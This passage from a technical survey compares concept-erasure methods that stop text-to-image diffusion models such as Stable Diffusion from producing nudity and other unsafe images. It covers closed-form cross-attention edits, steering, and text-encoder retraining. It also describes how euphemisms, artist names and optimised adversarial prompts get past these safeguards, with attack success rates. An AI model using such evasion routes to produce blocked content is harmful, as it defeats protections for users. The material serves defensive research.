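The developer should then try both prompts on the unedited model, because whether a prompt counts as unsafe depends on the images that model produces. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates a man in a jacket for "birthday suit", the pair is useless, because the method would learn to move a prompt that was already harmless. If the anchor sometimes produces a bare chest, the developer should revise it again.

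The euphemism also contains two ordinary words, "birthday" and "suit", so it would be sensible to add a prompt such as "a man in a grey suit at a birthday party" to the preservation set, which lists prompts whose effect the edit should not change. For Farashah and colleagues' recipe, the developer would write four more anchors with different clothes. For Chen and colleagues' recipe, the developer would put "a man in his birthday suit" and "a man in a linen shirt and trousers" into the same slot of each template.

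### Training on literal wording

None of the four recipes is likely to produce many unsafe prompts like that one. Farashah and colleagues print ten of their 50 unsafe prompts, of which eight contain "nude" and the other two contain "topless" and "without clothes". Sun and colleagues ruled out even synonyms, and Tu and colleagues' vocabulary consists of words like "bare" and "unclothed". Chen and colleagues do not print their list, but a request for filter words should mostly yield words found on a blacklist.

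These methods therefore rely on the text encoder to place a metaphor near the literal prompts, and there is some reason to doubt that it will. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that CLIP's text encoders do worse than ordinary language models such as BERT on tests of language understanding, although they link words to visual attributes well. Its own experiments test spelling mistakes, letter case and paraphrases in image search, so they are only indirectly relevant to metaphor. An idiom would cause trouble if CLIP connects it with nudity but still places it some distance from "nude".

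Some evidence suggests that training on a narrow set can generalise. Farashah and colleagues trained mostly on prompts about women, yet exposed male body parts on I2P became about as rare as female ones, and only eight detections of any kind remained. But generalising to a new subject is probably easier than generalising to a figure of speech.

I2P also contains prompts that imply nudity without any figure of speech. Tu and colleagues give the example of a prompt for an assassin striking a victim, in the style of Bouguereau, a nineteenth-century French painter known for his nudes. The prompt implies nudity through his name, which would not appear on a list of synonyms for nudity.

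The obvious remedy is to add implied prompts to the training pairs, which both main recipes allow. The developer would then have to test on metaphors that are not in the pairs. Otherwise, a low ASR might only show that the method had memorised a longer list of prompts.

### Concepts with no clear opposite

Safe counterparts are easy to write for prompts about nudity, because the same person can be described wearing clothes. Gore is nearly as easy. For example, "crimson bloomed across his shirt" can become "a man in a clean white shirt". Safe counterparts are much harder to write for hate, harassment and "shocking" content, which are three of the seven categories in I2P.

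"Shocking" describes a viewer's reaction, which many unrelated subjects can cause. An anchor such as "a calm scene" is safe but keeps none of the subject. Hate and harassment usually lie in a relation between people, or between a picture and the group it is used to mock, so there may be no single element to replace. The parent-category rule doesn't help either, because the parent of hatred is emotion, which an image model cannot draw in any definite way.

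Chen and colleagues erased all seven categories together, using 40 synonyms instead of 20. They do not say which opposites they used for these three. They scored the images with Q16, a classifier of inappropriate pictures. The table shows the share of images Q16 flagged before any erasure and after the closed-form edit alone.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.2% | 3.9% |
| Harassment | 19.7% | 3.4% |
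| Shocking | 42.1% | 4.0% |

FID was 12.07, about the same as for sexual content alone. These large reductions are somewhat surprising if the 40 synonyms had to cover all seven categories, which would leave fewer than six for each. But the classifier only detects whether an image is inappropriate. A model that generated a meadow for every hateful prompt would score well, so the table is no evidence that the anchors kept the context.

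Sun and colleagues' positive rewriting at least works as a procedure for any concept, because it uses GPT-4 to choose the opposite. It reduced the share of images flagged for "shocking" to 9.1%, from the same starting point of 42.1%. A more laborious option would be to split a vague category into concrete subjects, such as wounds or insects on food, and write ordinary pairs for each. That would probably work for much of what people find shocking, but it would work less well for hate, because the same drawing can insult one group and mean nothing to another.

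## Remapping prompts in the cross-attention layers

A developer who has pairs of unsafe and safe prompts can use them to change the matrices that the U-Net uses to process a prompt. TRCE, which Chen and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, does this in the first of its two stages. It computes new key and value matrices so that an unsafe prompt produces roughly the same keys and values as its anchor prompt. The second stage fine-tunes other parts of the U-Net to steer the early steps of generation away from unsafe images. Chen and colleagues' experiments with synonyms, templates and token positions used only the first stage.

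### The least-squares problem

Let $W$ be one of the original matrices ($W_K$ or $W_V$ in one cross-attention layer) and $W'$ its replacement. Let $e_i^m$ be the first end-of-text (EoT) vector of the $i$-th unsafe prompt, $e_i^s$ that of its anchor, and $e_j^k$ that of the $j$-th prompt in the preservation set. Chen and colleagues choose the $W'$ that minimises

$$J(W') = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\lVert W'e_i^m - We_i^s\bigr\rVert^2 + \eta\sum_{j=1}^{q}\bigl\lVert W'e_j^k - We_j^k\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

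The sum over $i$ is the erasure error, which is zero when the new matrix maps every unsafe vector to the output the old matrix gave for the anchor. The U-Net receives only keys and values, so the unsafe prompt would then have the same effect as the anchor at that position. The sum over $j$ is the preservation error, which is zero when harmless prompts keep their old keys and values. The weight $\eta$ scales the preservation error. At the default of 0.01, an error on the harmless set adds a hundredth as much to the total as an equal error on the unsafe set.

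$J$ is a quadratic function of $W'$, so its minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

$$2\sum_{i}\bigl(W'e_i^m - We_i^s\bigr)(e_i^m)^{\top} + 2\eta\sum_{j}\bigl(W'e_j^k - We_j^k\bigr)(e_j^k)^{\top} = 0 .$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W'$ on one side gives $W'B = A$, where

$$A = \sum_{i} We_i^s(e_i^m)^{\top} + \eta\sum_{j} We_j^k(e_j^k)^{\top}, \qquad B = \sum_{i} e_i^m(e_i^m)^{\top} + \eta\sum_{j} e_j^k(e_j^k)^{\top},$$

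and therefore $W' = AB^{-1}$. This is the closed-form edit. $B$ depends only on the text vectors, so a single inversion serves the keys and values of every layer, which is one reason such edits take so little time.

The solution exists only if $B$ has an inverse. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each text vector has 768 numbers, and each prompt adds at most one new direction to $B$. The 300 unsafe prompts therefore cover at most 300 of the 768 directions, and the preservation set has to supply the rest. UCE, the earlier closed-form method, avoids the problem with an extra term that penalises changes to the matrix in every direction. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which develops a sparse version of the edit, points out that this term guarantees the inverse. Gandikota and colleagues show that UCE with this term and no list of preserved concepts reduces to an older method, TIME, which protects all directions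 equally. Chen and colleagues' printed formula has no such term, so it needs enough varied harmless prompts to make $B$ invertible.

### A toy case with three coordinates

Suppose every text vector has three coordinates. The first is the setting (1 for a beach), the second is the keyword (1 for the word "nude") and the third is the meaning of the whole sentence (1 if it implies nudity). Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that keys and values equal the text vectors. The end-of-text vector of "a man in his birthday suit on a beach" is then $(1,0,1)$, because the prompt mentions a beach and implies nudity but doesn't contain the word "nude".

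A keyword edit maps $(0,1,0)$ to zero and preserves $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The formula gives

$$A = \mathrm{diag}(\eta,0,\eta), \qquad B = \mathrm{diag}(\eta,1,\eta), \qquad W' = AB^{-1} = \mathrm{diag}(1,0,1).$$

This matrix deletes the keyword coordinate and nothing else. Multiplying it by $(1,0,1)$ returns $(1,0,1)$, so the implied prompt reaches the U-Net unchanged.

An end-of-text edit maps $(1,0,1)$ to the anchor "a man in a linen shirt and trousers on a beach", whose vector is $(1,0,0)$. If it preserves $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the formula gives

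$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1+\eta & 0 & 1\\ 0 & \eta & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1+\eta & 0 & 1\\ 0 & \eta & 0\\ 1 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \mathrm{diag}(1,1,0).$$

The implied prompt becomes $(1,0,0)$. It loses the nudity but keeps the beach, because the anchor also had a beach. If the anchor had been "a bowl of fruit", with the vector $(0,0,0)$, the implied prompt would have become $(0,0,0)$ and lost the beach too.

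The weight $\eta$ cancels out of both results because, in each case, a single matrix can satisfy every requirement exactly, so their relative weights don't matter.

### Why real vectors do not separate so cleanly

CLIP has no coordinate reserved for implied nudity. Each of the 768 numbers contributes to many meanings, and harmless prompts share directions with unsafe ones. Let "a man in swimming trunks on a beach" have the vector $(1,0,\tfrac12)$, since it involves a good deal of bare skin, and suppose that the edit can only multiply the third coordinate by some factor $w$. The erasure error is $w^2$ and the preservation error is $\eta(\tfrac12 w-\tfrac12)^2$. Their sum is smallest at

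$$w = \frac{\eta}{4+\eta}.$$

With $\eta=1$, $w$ is 0.2, so the unsafe prompt keeps a fifth of its implied nudity, and the swimmer prompt loses four fifths of a coordinate it should keep. With $\eta=4$, both prompts keep half. No value of $\eta$ removes the nudity while preserving the swimmer prompt's coordinate, because the same value applies to both prompts.

A real matrix has far more freedom than this, but it is still linear. It maps a direction the same way whatever else the vector contains, so it cannot map swimmers differently unless the encoder places them in a somewhat different direction. Linearity is also why an edit built from literal prompts may miss an idiom, since nothing in the erasure sum removes a direction those prompts never use.

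### One vector per prompt, and the choice of $\eta$

Each prompt contributes only its first end-of-text vector to the sums. Chen and colleagues found that the end-of-text vectors in a prompt resemble one another, so adding the rest would mostly repeat the same equation and require more computation. The new matrix still multiplies the vector at every position, so the keys and values of the filler end-of-text vectors change too. Using only the first vector probably works best for short prompts, since *STEDiff* reports that the filler vectors differ more from the first one when the prompt is complex.

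Adding the start-of-text vector to the edit made it slightly worse, raising the ASR from 5.05% to 6.56% on the "sexual" prompts of I2P. This may be because the new term competes with the erasure. Under CLIP's causal mask, the unsafe prompt and its anchor have the same start-of-text vector $e$, so the term is $\lVert W'e-We\rVert^2$, which is another preservation constraint at full weight. However, an extra preservation constraint does not explain why FID also rose, from 11.94 to 12.31.

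The trade-off in $\eta$ is easy to see in the results for the text edit alone:

| $\eta$ | ASR on I2P ("sexual") | Mean ASR, adversarial sets | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3.54% | 4.91% | 13.87 | 30.24 |
| 0.005 | 4.73% | 6.92% | 12.82 | 30.40 |
| 0.01 | 5.05% | 9.79% | 11.94 | 30.69 |
| 0.02 | 7.20% | 13.52% | 11.57 | 30.78 |

Cutting $\eta$ tenfold removed nearly two thirds of the remaining adversarial failures but made ordinary images noticeably less like the original model's. At its strongest setting, the method did about as much damage to ordinary images as UCE (an FID of 13.87 against 13.64), but its failure rate on the adversarial sets was 4.91%, compared with 27.11% for UCE. This comparison is fairer than one at the default setting because the two methods did similar damage.

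### Repeating the edit

Lowering $\eta$ is a blunt way to deal with what the first edit missed. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced a more targeted method, RECE. It starts with a UCE edit, then computes new text vectors that still make the edited model produce the erased concept, and erases those too. Both steps have closed-form solutions, and the whole process takes about three seconds.

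The toy case shows why such vectors exist. Suppose an imperfect keyword edit multiplies the keyword coordinate by 0.2 instead of zero. The vector $(0,5,0)$ then still produces $(0,1,0)$, which is what the erased word used to produce. Erasing $(0,5,0)$ as well shrinks the coordinate further. RECE adds a regularisation term when it computes the new vectors, to limit the harm to unrelated concepts.

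In Chen and colleagues' tests, mean ASR on the four adversarial sets fell from 27.11% with UCE to 19.23% with RECE, while FID rose from 13.64 to 14.21. They call RECE the first erasure study to address adversarial prompts but describe its gain in robustness as limited, possibly because RECE looks for other ways to produce what the keyword produced. If an implied prompt produces nudity through a different direction, as $(1,0,1)$ does in the toy case, strengthening the keyword edit does not change that direction.

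### Steering the first steps

TRCE's second stage changes how the U-Net turns a noisy latent into an image. It fine-tunes the self-attention layers and the query matrices $W_Q$, neither of which takes the text as input, and keeps the new key and value matrices from the first stage.

Chen and colleagues first ran the original model on the unsafe prompts and saved the latents from 100 generations of 50 steps each. Training uses latents from the first 25 steps, before the model has settled the details of the picture. For each saved latent $z_t$, a frozen copy of the original U-Net makes an exaggerated unsafe prediction and an exaggerated safe one:

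$$f_u = \epsilon(z_t,\emptyset)+\beta\bigl(\epsilon(z_t,c^m)-\epsilon(z_t,\emptyset)\bigr), \qquad f_s = \epsilon(z_t,\emptyset)+\beta\bigl(\epsilon(z_t,c^s)-\epsilon(z_t,\emptyset)\bigr).$$

Here $c^m$ is the unsafe concept, $c^s$ its safe opposite, and $\beta$, which they set to 15, is the strength of the exaggeration. If $\hat\epsilon$ is the prediction of the model in training, the loss is

$$L_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max\bigl(\lVert\hat\epsilon-f_s\rVert^2-\lVert\hat\epsilon-f_u\rVert^2+\gamma,\;0\bigr)\Bigr].$$

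This is a triplet loss, which compares one prediction with a good example and a bad one. It falls to zero once $\hat\epsilon$ is closer to the safe prediction than to the unsafe one by the margin $\gamma = 0.01$. Until then, its gradient with respect to $\hat\epsilon$ is $2(f_u-f_s)$, or $2\beta\,(\epsilon(z_t,c^m)-\epsilon(z_t,c^s))$. Training therefore pushes $\hat\epsilon$ only along the difference between the unsafe concept and the safe one, and not along anything the safe and unsafe predictions share, such as the background already visible in the latent.

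A second loss, with a weight of 100, keeps the model's predictions for the empty prompt close to the original ones on 2,000 separately generated samples. Without it, the mean adversarial ASR dropped to 0.27%, but FID rose from 12.08 to 14.64. Replacing the triplet loss with simple imitation of the safe prediction raised the adversarial ASR from 1.33% to 2.29%, so the push away from the unsafe prediction helps a little. The exaggeration has a larger effect, since the adversarial ASR was 4.94% with $\beta=3$.

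Changing only the early predictions can be enough because the sampler is deterministic. Once the starting noise is fixed, each latent follows from the one before, so a small early change carries through to the final image. Training takes about five minutes on one consumer graphics card.

### Why neither stage is enough alone

On the 931 "sexual" prompts of I2P, the ASR was 5.05% (47 images) with the text edit alone, 13.86% (129 images) with steering alone, and 1.29% (12 images) with both. Steering alone fails because the original key and value matrices still supply the unsafe meaning at every later step, so the image can drift back towards nudity. The text edit alone fails when some unsafe meaning survives the new matrices. It may also fail when the model adds nudity that the prompt barely suggested. Steering has an advantage in that case because Chen and colleagues train it on the model's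 predictions for the empty prompt as well as for the unsafe concept.

A rough calculation supports the idea that the stages help each other. On I2P, the text edit alone left about 15% of the unedited model's failures, and steering alone left about 40%. If the stages failed independently, about 6% of the failures, or 19 images, should remain after both, but only 12 did. On the adversarial sets, the same calculation predicts a mean ASR of about 5%, while Chen and colleagues measured 1.33%. Steering evidently works better once the text edit has weakened the prompt's influence on the image.

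Adding the remapping stage also improves robustness with less loss of image quality than lowering $\eta$. With $\eta$ at 0.02, the mildest setting, the two stages together left 2.36% on the adversarial sets at an FID of 11.67. The text edit alone, at its strongest setting, left twice as much and reduced image quality more.

The full comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is below. SafeGen works on the U-Net's self-attention layers, using training images instead of text.

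| Method | I2P ("sexual") | MMA | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 34.69% | 79.00% | 84.00% | 59.49% | 57.75% | – | 30.97 |
| ESD | 31.15% | 58.50% | 82.67% | 50.63% | 77.46% | 12.18 | 31.21 |
| UCE | 8.16% | 30.80% | 44.00% | 13.92% | 19.72% | 13.64 | 30.92 |
| RECE | 6.34% | 23.10% | 32.00% | 6.33% | 15.49% | 14.21 | 30.79 |
| MACE | 7.09% | 10.60% | 8.00% | 10.13% | 11.27% | 17.44 | 28.84 |
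| SafeGen | 11.39% | 0.40% | 8.70% | 13.75% | 21.98% | 11.77 | 31.06 |
| TRCE, text edit | 5.05% | 7.80% | 8.00% | 11.39% | 11.97% | 11.94 | 30.69 |
| TRCE, steering | 13.86% | 35.00% | 48.00% | 26.76% | 35.00% | 11.03 | 31.04 |
| TRCE, both | 1.29% | 1.40% | 2.00% | 1.27% | 0.70% | 12.08 | 30.71 |

TRCE has the lowest ASR on every set except MMA, where SafeGen does better. The text edit alone only ties with MACE on P4D and does slightly worse on Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, although MACE damages ordinary images much more. Those last two sets are small, and TRCE's final score on each amounts to a single failure.

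These scores measure resistance to existing prompts. Chen and colleagues did not optimise new prompts against TRCE, and an attacker with access to the edited model would presumably do better than 0.70%.

### Seven categories at once

When Chen and colleagues erased all seven I2P categories together, they trained the steering stage on 300 saved generations instead of 100. The table gives the share of images Q16 flagged in each category.

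| Category | Unedited | RECE | MACE | TRCE, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.2% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Harassment | 19.7% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Violence | 40.1% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| Self-harm | 35.5% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Sexual | 54.5% | 8.6% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Shocking | 42.1% | 9.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Illegal activity | 19.4% | 6.1% | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| Overall | 35.6% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 2.0% |

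The text edit alone already reached 3.6% overall, so most of the improvement comes from the closed-form step. FID was 12.11, close to the result for nudity alone. MACE's FID rose to 56.33 and its CLIP score fell to 21.66, so it had largely stopped following ordinary prompts. RECE's figures come from its own paper because Chen and colleagues could not obtain the settings for erasing several concepts, so that column is less comparable than the others.

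The damage scores are the more impressive part of this result, since a badly damaged model can also do well on Q16, as MACE did with 5.8% overall.

### Removing the concept from the values

TRCE changes the keys and values together, but evidence from a different method suggests that changing the keys may do more harm than good. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves all the model's weights unchanged and corrects the value vectors during generation. In a test of erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy from FLUX, a newer model, correcting the text's values lowered the CLIP score, which measures the match with Snoopy, from 28.08 to 20.10. Correcting keys and values together lowered it only slightly further, to 19.95, but raised the FID for pictures of ordinary dogs from 9.25 to 78.22. Correcting only the keys barely erased Snoopy.

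This makes sense because changing the keys can redistribute attention across the whole image. But the experiment covers one named character in one model, and FLUX mixes text and image differently from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Chen and colleagues did not try editing only $W_V$ in TRCE, which would be easy and might reduce its FID.

Uni-AdaVD represents the target concept as a value vector $\hat v$. For each value $v$ of an incoming prompt, it measures how far $v$ points in the direction of $\hat v$ and subtracts that part:

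$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{\hat v^{\top}v}{\hat v^{\top}\hat v}\,\hat v, \qquad \delta = \frac{s}{1+\exp\bigl(-100(\cos(\hat v,v)-\tau)\bigr)}.$$

The factor $\delta$ is close to zero when the cosine similarity between the two vectors is below the threshold $\tau$, and close to $s$ when it is above. With $s=1$, the method removes exactly the part of $v$ that lies along the concept, and with $s=2$, it reverses that part. Like Tu and colleagues' method, Uni-AdaVD has no anchor prompt to direct the image towards clothing.

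Zhou and colleagues use different settings for "explicit" and "implicit" concepts. These terms classify the concept, regardless of whether the prompt states or implies it. Explicit concepts are things with names, such as Snoopy or Van Gogh's style. Implicit concepts are safety categories such as nudity and violence, so nudity counts as implicit even when the prompt says "nudity" outright.

| Setting for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Explicit concept | Implicit concept |
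|---|---|---|
| Source of the target vector | The last word of the subject | The average from that word to the end-of-text token |
| Threshold $\tau$ | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Strength $s$ | 2 | 1 |

They based the distinction on a masking test. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, deleting the values at the word positions removed Snoopy, while deleting those at the end-of-text positions was more effective at removing nudity. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' attention-silencing test and suggests that the importance of the end-of-text vectors depends on the concept. Someone who tested only named characters could reasonably conclude that the words matter most.

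In the toy case, the explicit setting would take $(0,1,0)$ as the target. The implied prompt $(1,0,1)$ has no similarity to this target, so it passes through unchanged. The implicit setting would average the keyword vector with the end-of-text vector $(0,0,1)$, which gives $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The cosine similarity between this average and the implied prompt is 0.5, just above the threshold of 0.43, and the correction produces $(1,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Half of the implied nudity remains, so the correction is weaker than TRCE's edit, at least in three dimensions.

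On I2P, Uni-AdaVD lowered NudeNet's total from 406 for the unedited model to 26, compared with 56 for UCE and 39 for RECE. The total of 406 is well below the sum of the separate body-part counts, so it probably counts images. Optimised prompts were much harder for Uni-AdaVD, which left 6.50% on MMA, 41.13% on UnlearnDiffAtk and an average of 27.17% over the four adversarial sets. Zhou and colleagues did not test TRCE, and their scores for UCE differ too much from Chen and colleagues' for the two papers' figures to be compared directly.

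In their failure cases, nudity sometimes remained at the default strength ($s = 1$) when it came from a combination of elements in the prompt. The examples mention Bouguereau's bathers and the comics artist Milo Manara. Raising $s$ to 1.5 removed the nudity. This is what one would expect if an artist's name points only partly in the direction of "nudity", but some words in the printed prompts are masked, so the prompts may also have named the concept.

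### What carries over to newer models

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections, and that closed-form methods differ in how well they preserve unrelated features. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with this. UCE lowered the nudity total from 460 to 162 on FLUX and from 351 to 131 on Stable Diffusion 3, while Uni-AdaVD lowered it to 146 and 60, respectively. Both methods still help on these models, but far less than on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

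TRCE's choice of vector may carry over to models like FLUX less well than its formula does. FLUX relies on T5, in which every word can draw on the whole prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that masking either the words or the end-of-text positions in T5 did not reliably remove a concept, and they average the vectors of all the words instead. A version of TRCE for such a model would probably need a similar average or one equation for each position. Chen and colleagues tested TRCE only on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

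The idea behind the second stage looks easier to apply elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues found that correcting FLUX during the first 6 of 30 steps was enough to remove Snoopy, but starting after the sixth step was not.

### Separate weights for the last positions

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) also changes how the cross-attention layers process the end of the prompt, but it trains the change instead of computing it. It gives the last four of the 77 positions their own key and value matrices, called the safe adapter, and passes the other 73 through the original matrices with small trainable additions. In any prompt of ordinary length, the last four positions are filler copies of EoT, so the adapter acts on a summary of the prompt, much as TRCE does.

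Han and Li use no pairs of prompts. The model draws pictures for four words ("nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic"), and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise a score that combines two rewards:

- The safety reward comes from an image classifier. It adds the classifier's score for "neutral" and subtracts twice its score for "porn".
- The alignment reward uses a captioning model to describe each picture, deletes sexual words from the caption, and measures how well the picture matches what is left. It also measures the match with "a photo of person wearing cloth", which acts as a single anchor for everything.

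The alignment reward is meant to stop the model from getting a high safety score by generating arbitrary harmless pictures. When Han and Li trained with the safety reward alone, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.05 after 10 rounds to 29.84 after 50.

The number of exposed body parts on the full I2P set fell from 810 to 38, compared with 92 for RECE and 117 for MACE. No prompt from Ring-A-Bell or MMA produced an image counted as nude, and one of 272 from P4D did. These results look better than TRCE's, but Han and Li did not include TRCE in their comparison, and their adversarial test ignores some body parts that NudeNet can detect. FID was 26.73, compared with 19.59 for the unedited model and 22.12 for RECE, so the extra robustness came with some loss of quality in ordinary images. Some harmless prompts produced visibly worse pictures, and Han and Li note that reinforcement learning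 can push a model towards a cartoon style. Training took 12 GPU-hours.

The choice of four positions has little support. The share of safe images on I2P was 97.96% with 4 positions, 83.67% with 8, 96.78% with 16 and 83.35% with 32. Han and Li suggest that larger adapters may need longer training, but that would not explain why 16 positions did so much better than 8. The erratic results may reflect variability in the training more than where the meaning lies.

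They also ran a small test closer to implied meaning, generating ten images for each prompt. The prompts contained only the name of an artist known for nudes, such as Klimt or Bouguereau, or a suggestive phrase such as "painting of lust personification". The unedited model produced safe images 66.1% of the time, RECE 97.3% and ForceForget 100%. RECE's result is surprisingly good for a method that starts from keywords. Artists' names may therefore be an easier kind of implied prompt than one would expect from the argument about keywords, at least when the detector counts only the more explicit body parts.

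Han and Li call the comparison set explicit, but it consists of 200 real prompts whose text a classifier had rated as mostly harmless, although their images had set off Stable Diffusion's own filter. Many of those prompts probably implied nudity without naming it. RECE produced safe images for 96.0% of the 200 prompts and ForceForget for all of them.

A last experiment shows a limit of any method that works by remapping text. Han and Li gave each edited model a nude picture as a starting point, along with a prompt. RECE then produced a safe image only 28.6% of the time and MACE only 8.4%, because the unsafe content could come from the picture instead of the prompt. ForceForget produced a safe image 96.4% of the time, which suggests that its training changed more than how the model interprets text. The safe adapter cannot be moved directly to FLUX, where text and image positions attend to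 each other.

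## Retraining the text encoder

TRCE and the other cross-attention methods change what the U-Net does with a prompt embedding. A developer can instead leave the U-Net unchanged and retrain the text encoder so that an unsafe prompt produces an embedding without the unsafe meaning.

### The case for freezing the image network

One argument for retraining the encoder is that a linear edit can treat two phrases differently only if the encoder already separates them. Retraining, which can adjust many layers of self-attention, could in principle change the vectors for "birthday suit" without changing those for "birthday party" or "grey suit".

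Another argument for retraining the text encoder is that editing the U-Net is more likely to damage something else. Farashah and colleagues cite evidence that visual attributes are stored in a few components of the text encoder but spread across many layers of the U-Net. Different image models often share an encoder, so a developer can also copy a retrained one from model to model.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the choice directly on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They applied ESD, the older fine-tuning method, and their own method, AdvUnlearn, to each part of the model separately. They optimised the adversarial prompts against each edited model, which is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. FID here measures distance from real photographs, so the unedited model also has a score.

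| Method | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Both methods erased far more when they trained the encoder than when they trained the U-Net. But ESD's FID more than tripled with encoder training, so the encoder is also easy to damage. The methods below differ mostly in how they protect harmless prompts.

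### The first attempts

AdvUnlearn uses adversarial training, a technique from image classification in which a model trains on inputs chosen to defeat it. Each of its 1,000 rounds begins with an automated search for an input that brings the concept back in the current model. The encoder then takes a training step to reduce

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^{*}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\tilde c)\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

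where $c^{*}$ is the input from the search, $\tilde c$ is a harmless prompt, and $\theta_0$ is the original model. The first term is ESD's loss, which steers the noise prediction away from the concept. The second keeps predictions for harmless prompts close to the original ones. Zhang and colleagues used 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", after a language model had removed any that were related to the concept.

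Training changes only the encoder, but every step also has to run the U-Net because the loss depends on its output. At 78.57 seconds per round, 1,000 rounds take about 22 hours on the graphics card that Zhang and colleagues used. Farashah and colleagues put the training time at about 15 hours, perhaps because their hardware was faster. Using one search step per round instead of 30 cuts the time per round to 12.13 seconds, but the ASR is then 28.87%.

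AdvUnlearn also noticeably reduced the CLIP score, from 31.1 to 29.0. The encoder transferred to other models without further training, though unevenly. ASR fell from 95.74% to 16.20% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to version 1.4, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% on DreamShaper, which has a different style.

Safe-CLIP, also from 2024, fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder on a large dataset to remove unsafe concepts. It has little effect on ordinary images, but Farashah and colleagues still measured a mean attack success rate of 55.96% on three adversarial sets, compared with 92.58% for the unedited model.

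Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) designed a later method, *SAGE*, with implied prompts in mind. They call the weakness of keyword erasure the "word concept abyss", and their examples of prompts that it misses include the names of porn stars. SAGE keeps ESD's target and trains only the encoder. It starts from a sentence that names the concept and searches outwards for inputs that the original encoder places far from that sentence but the retrained encoder still places near the concept. This is a sensible way to look for what a keyword misses, but the search moves through vectors rather than language, so it is not guaranteed to pass near a phrase a person would use.

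SAGE also reduces the computation needed to protect harmless prompts through the U-Net. Zhu and colleagues note that a 40 GB graphics card can process only about five such prompts at a time, so they compare the encoder's vectors for a larger batch and run the U-Net only on the prompts whose vectors have drifted most.

### Moving vectors without running the U-Net

SafeText and DES, both from 2025, drop the U-Net from training altogether and define their targets in the encoder's own output.

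Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, use a very simple loss. If $\tau$ is the original encoder and $\tau'$ the new one, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\lVert\tau'(p)-\tau(p)\rVert + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\bigl|\cos(\tau'(p),\tau(p))\bigr| ,$$

with $\lambda=0.2$. Safe prompts should keep their embeddings, and unsafe prompts should end up at right angles to where they were. There is no anchor prompt, so the loss doesn't specify what the model should draw instead.

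Hu and colleagues chose an angle rather than a distance because of a small experiment on unsafe embeddings. Rotating an embedding by a fixed distance removed 99.3% of exposed body parts in the resulting images, while stretching it by the same distance removed 35.7%. Harmless images were sensitive to both changes, so the first term uses ordinary distance.

SafeText removed at least 98.4% of exposed body parts on each of seven test sets. It also changed harmless images much less than the six methods Hu and colleagues compared it with. Its score on LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, was about 0.21, compared with 0.51 to 0.67 for AdvUnlearn. Its removal rate stayed above 90% on five other models.

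Retraining the text encoder takes a lot of data. SafeText trains on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a site where users share prompts. Such a large collection of real prompts should include many that only imply nudity. But Hu and colleagues kept an unsafe prompt only if a text classifier also flagged it, and this filter probably removed many of the innocently worded ones.

Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, do give each unsafe prompt a destination. Their method, DES, starts from 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. For each unsafe vector, it finds the safe vector $s^{*}$ that is least similar to it, then subtracts a multiple of the vector $n$ for the word "nudity":

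$$t = s^{*} - \alpha\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert} .$$

Training combines three losses. The first pulls each unsafe vector towards its target $t$. The second keeps safe vectors from changing much, but constrains them less if they already resemble the vector for "nudity". The third pulls the "nudity" vector towards the vector for an empty prompt, so that an attacker who extracts it gets nothing useful.

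DES does nearly the opposite of choosing an anchor with a similar context. It selects the safe prompt that has least in common with the unsafe one, on the assumption that a larger move is more robust. In one of Ahn and Jung's successful examples, an adversarial prompt now produces a painting of a fox. The painting is safe, but it would confuse a user who had innocently asked for a man on a beach.

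DES works very well as a pure defence. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced the number of exposed body parts on I2P from 851 to 16, compared with 27 for AdvUnlearn. Training takes about 90 seconds. The CLIP score fell from 26.46 to 25.52 with DES and to 23.82 with AdvUnlearn.

Ahn and Jung also examined why training on readable prompts should protect against optimised adversarial prompts. Before training, the vectors of adversarial prompts had a positive similarity to "nudity". Afterwards the similarity was negative, even though the training data contained no adversarial prompts. Training therefore seems to move a whole region of the embedding space, and it should also move any euphemism that CLIP places in that region. It is an open question whether CLIP places euphemisms there, as it is for the closed-form edits.

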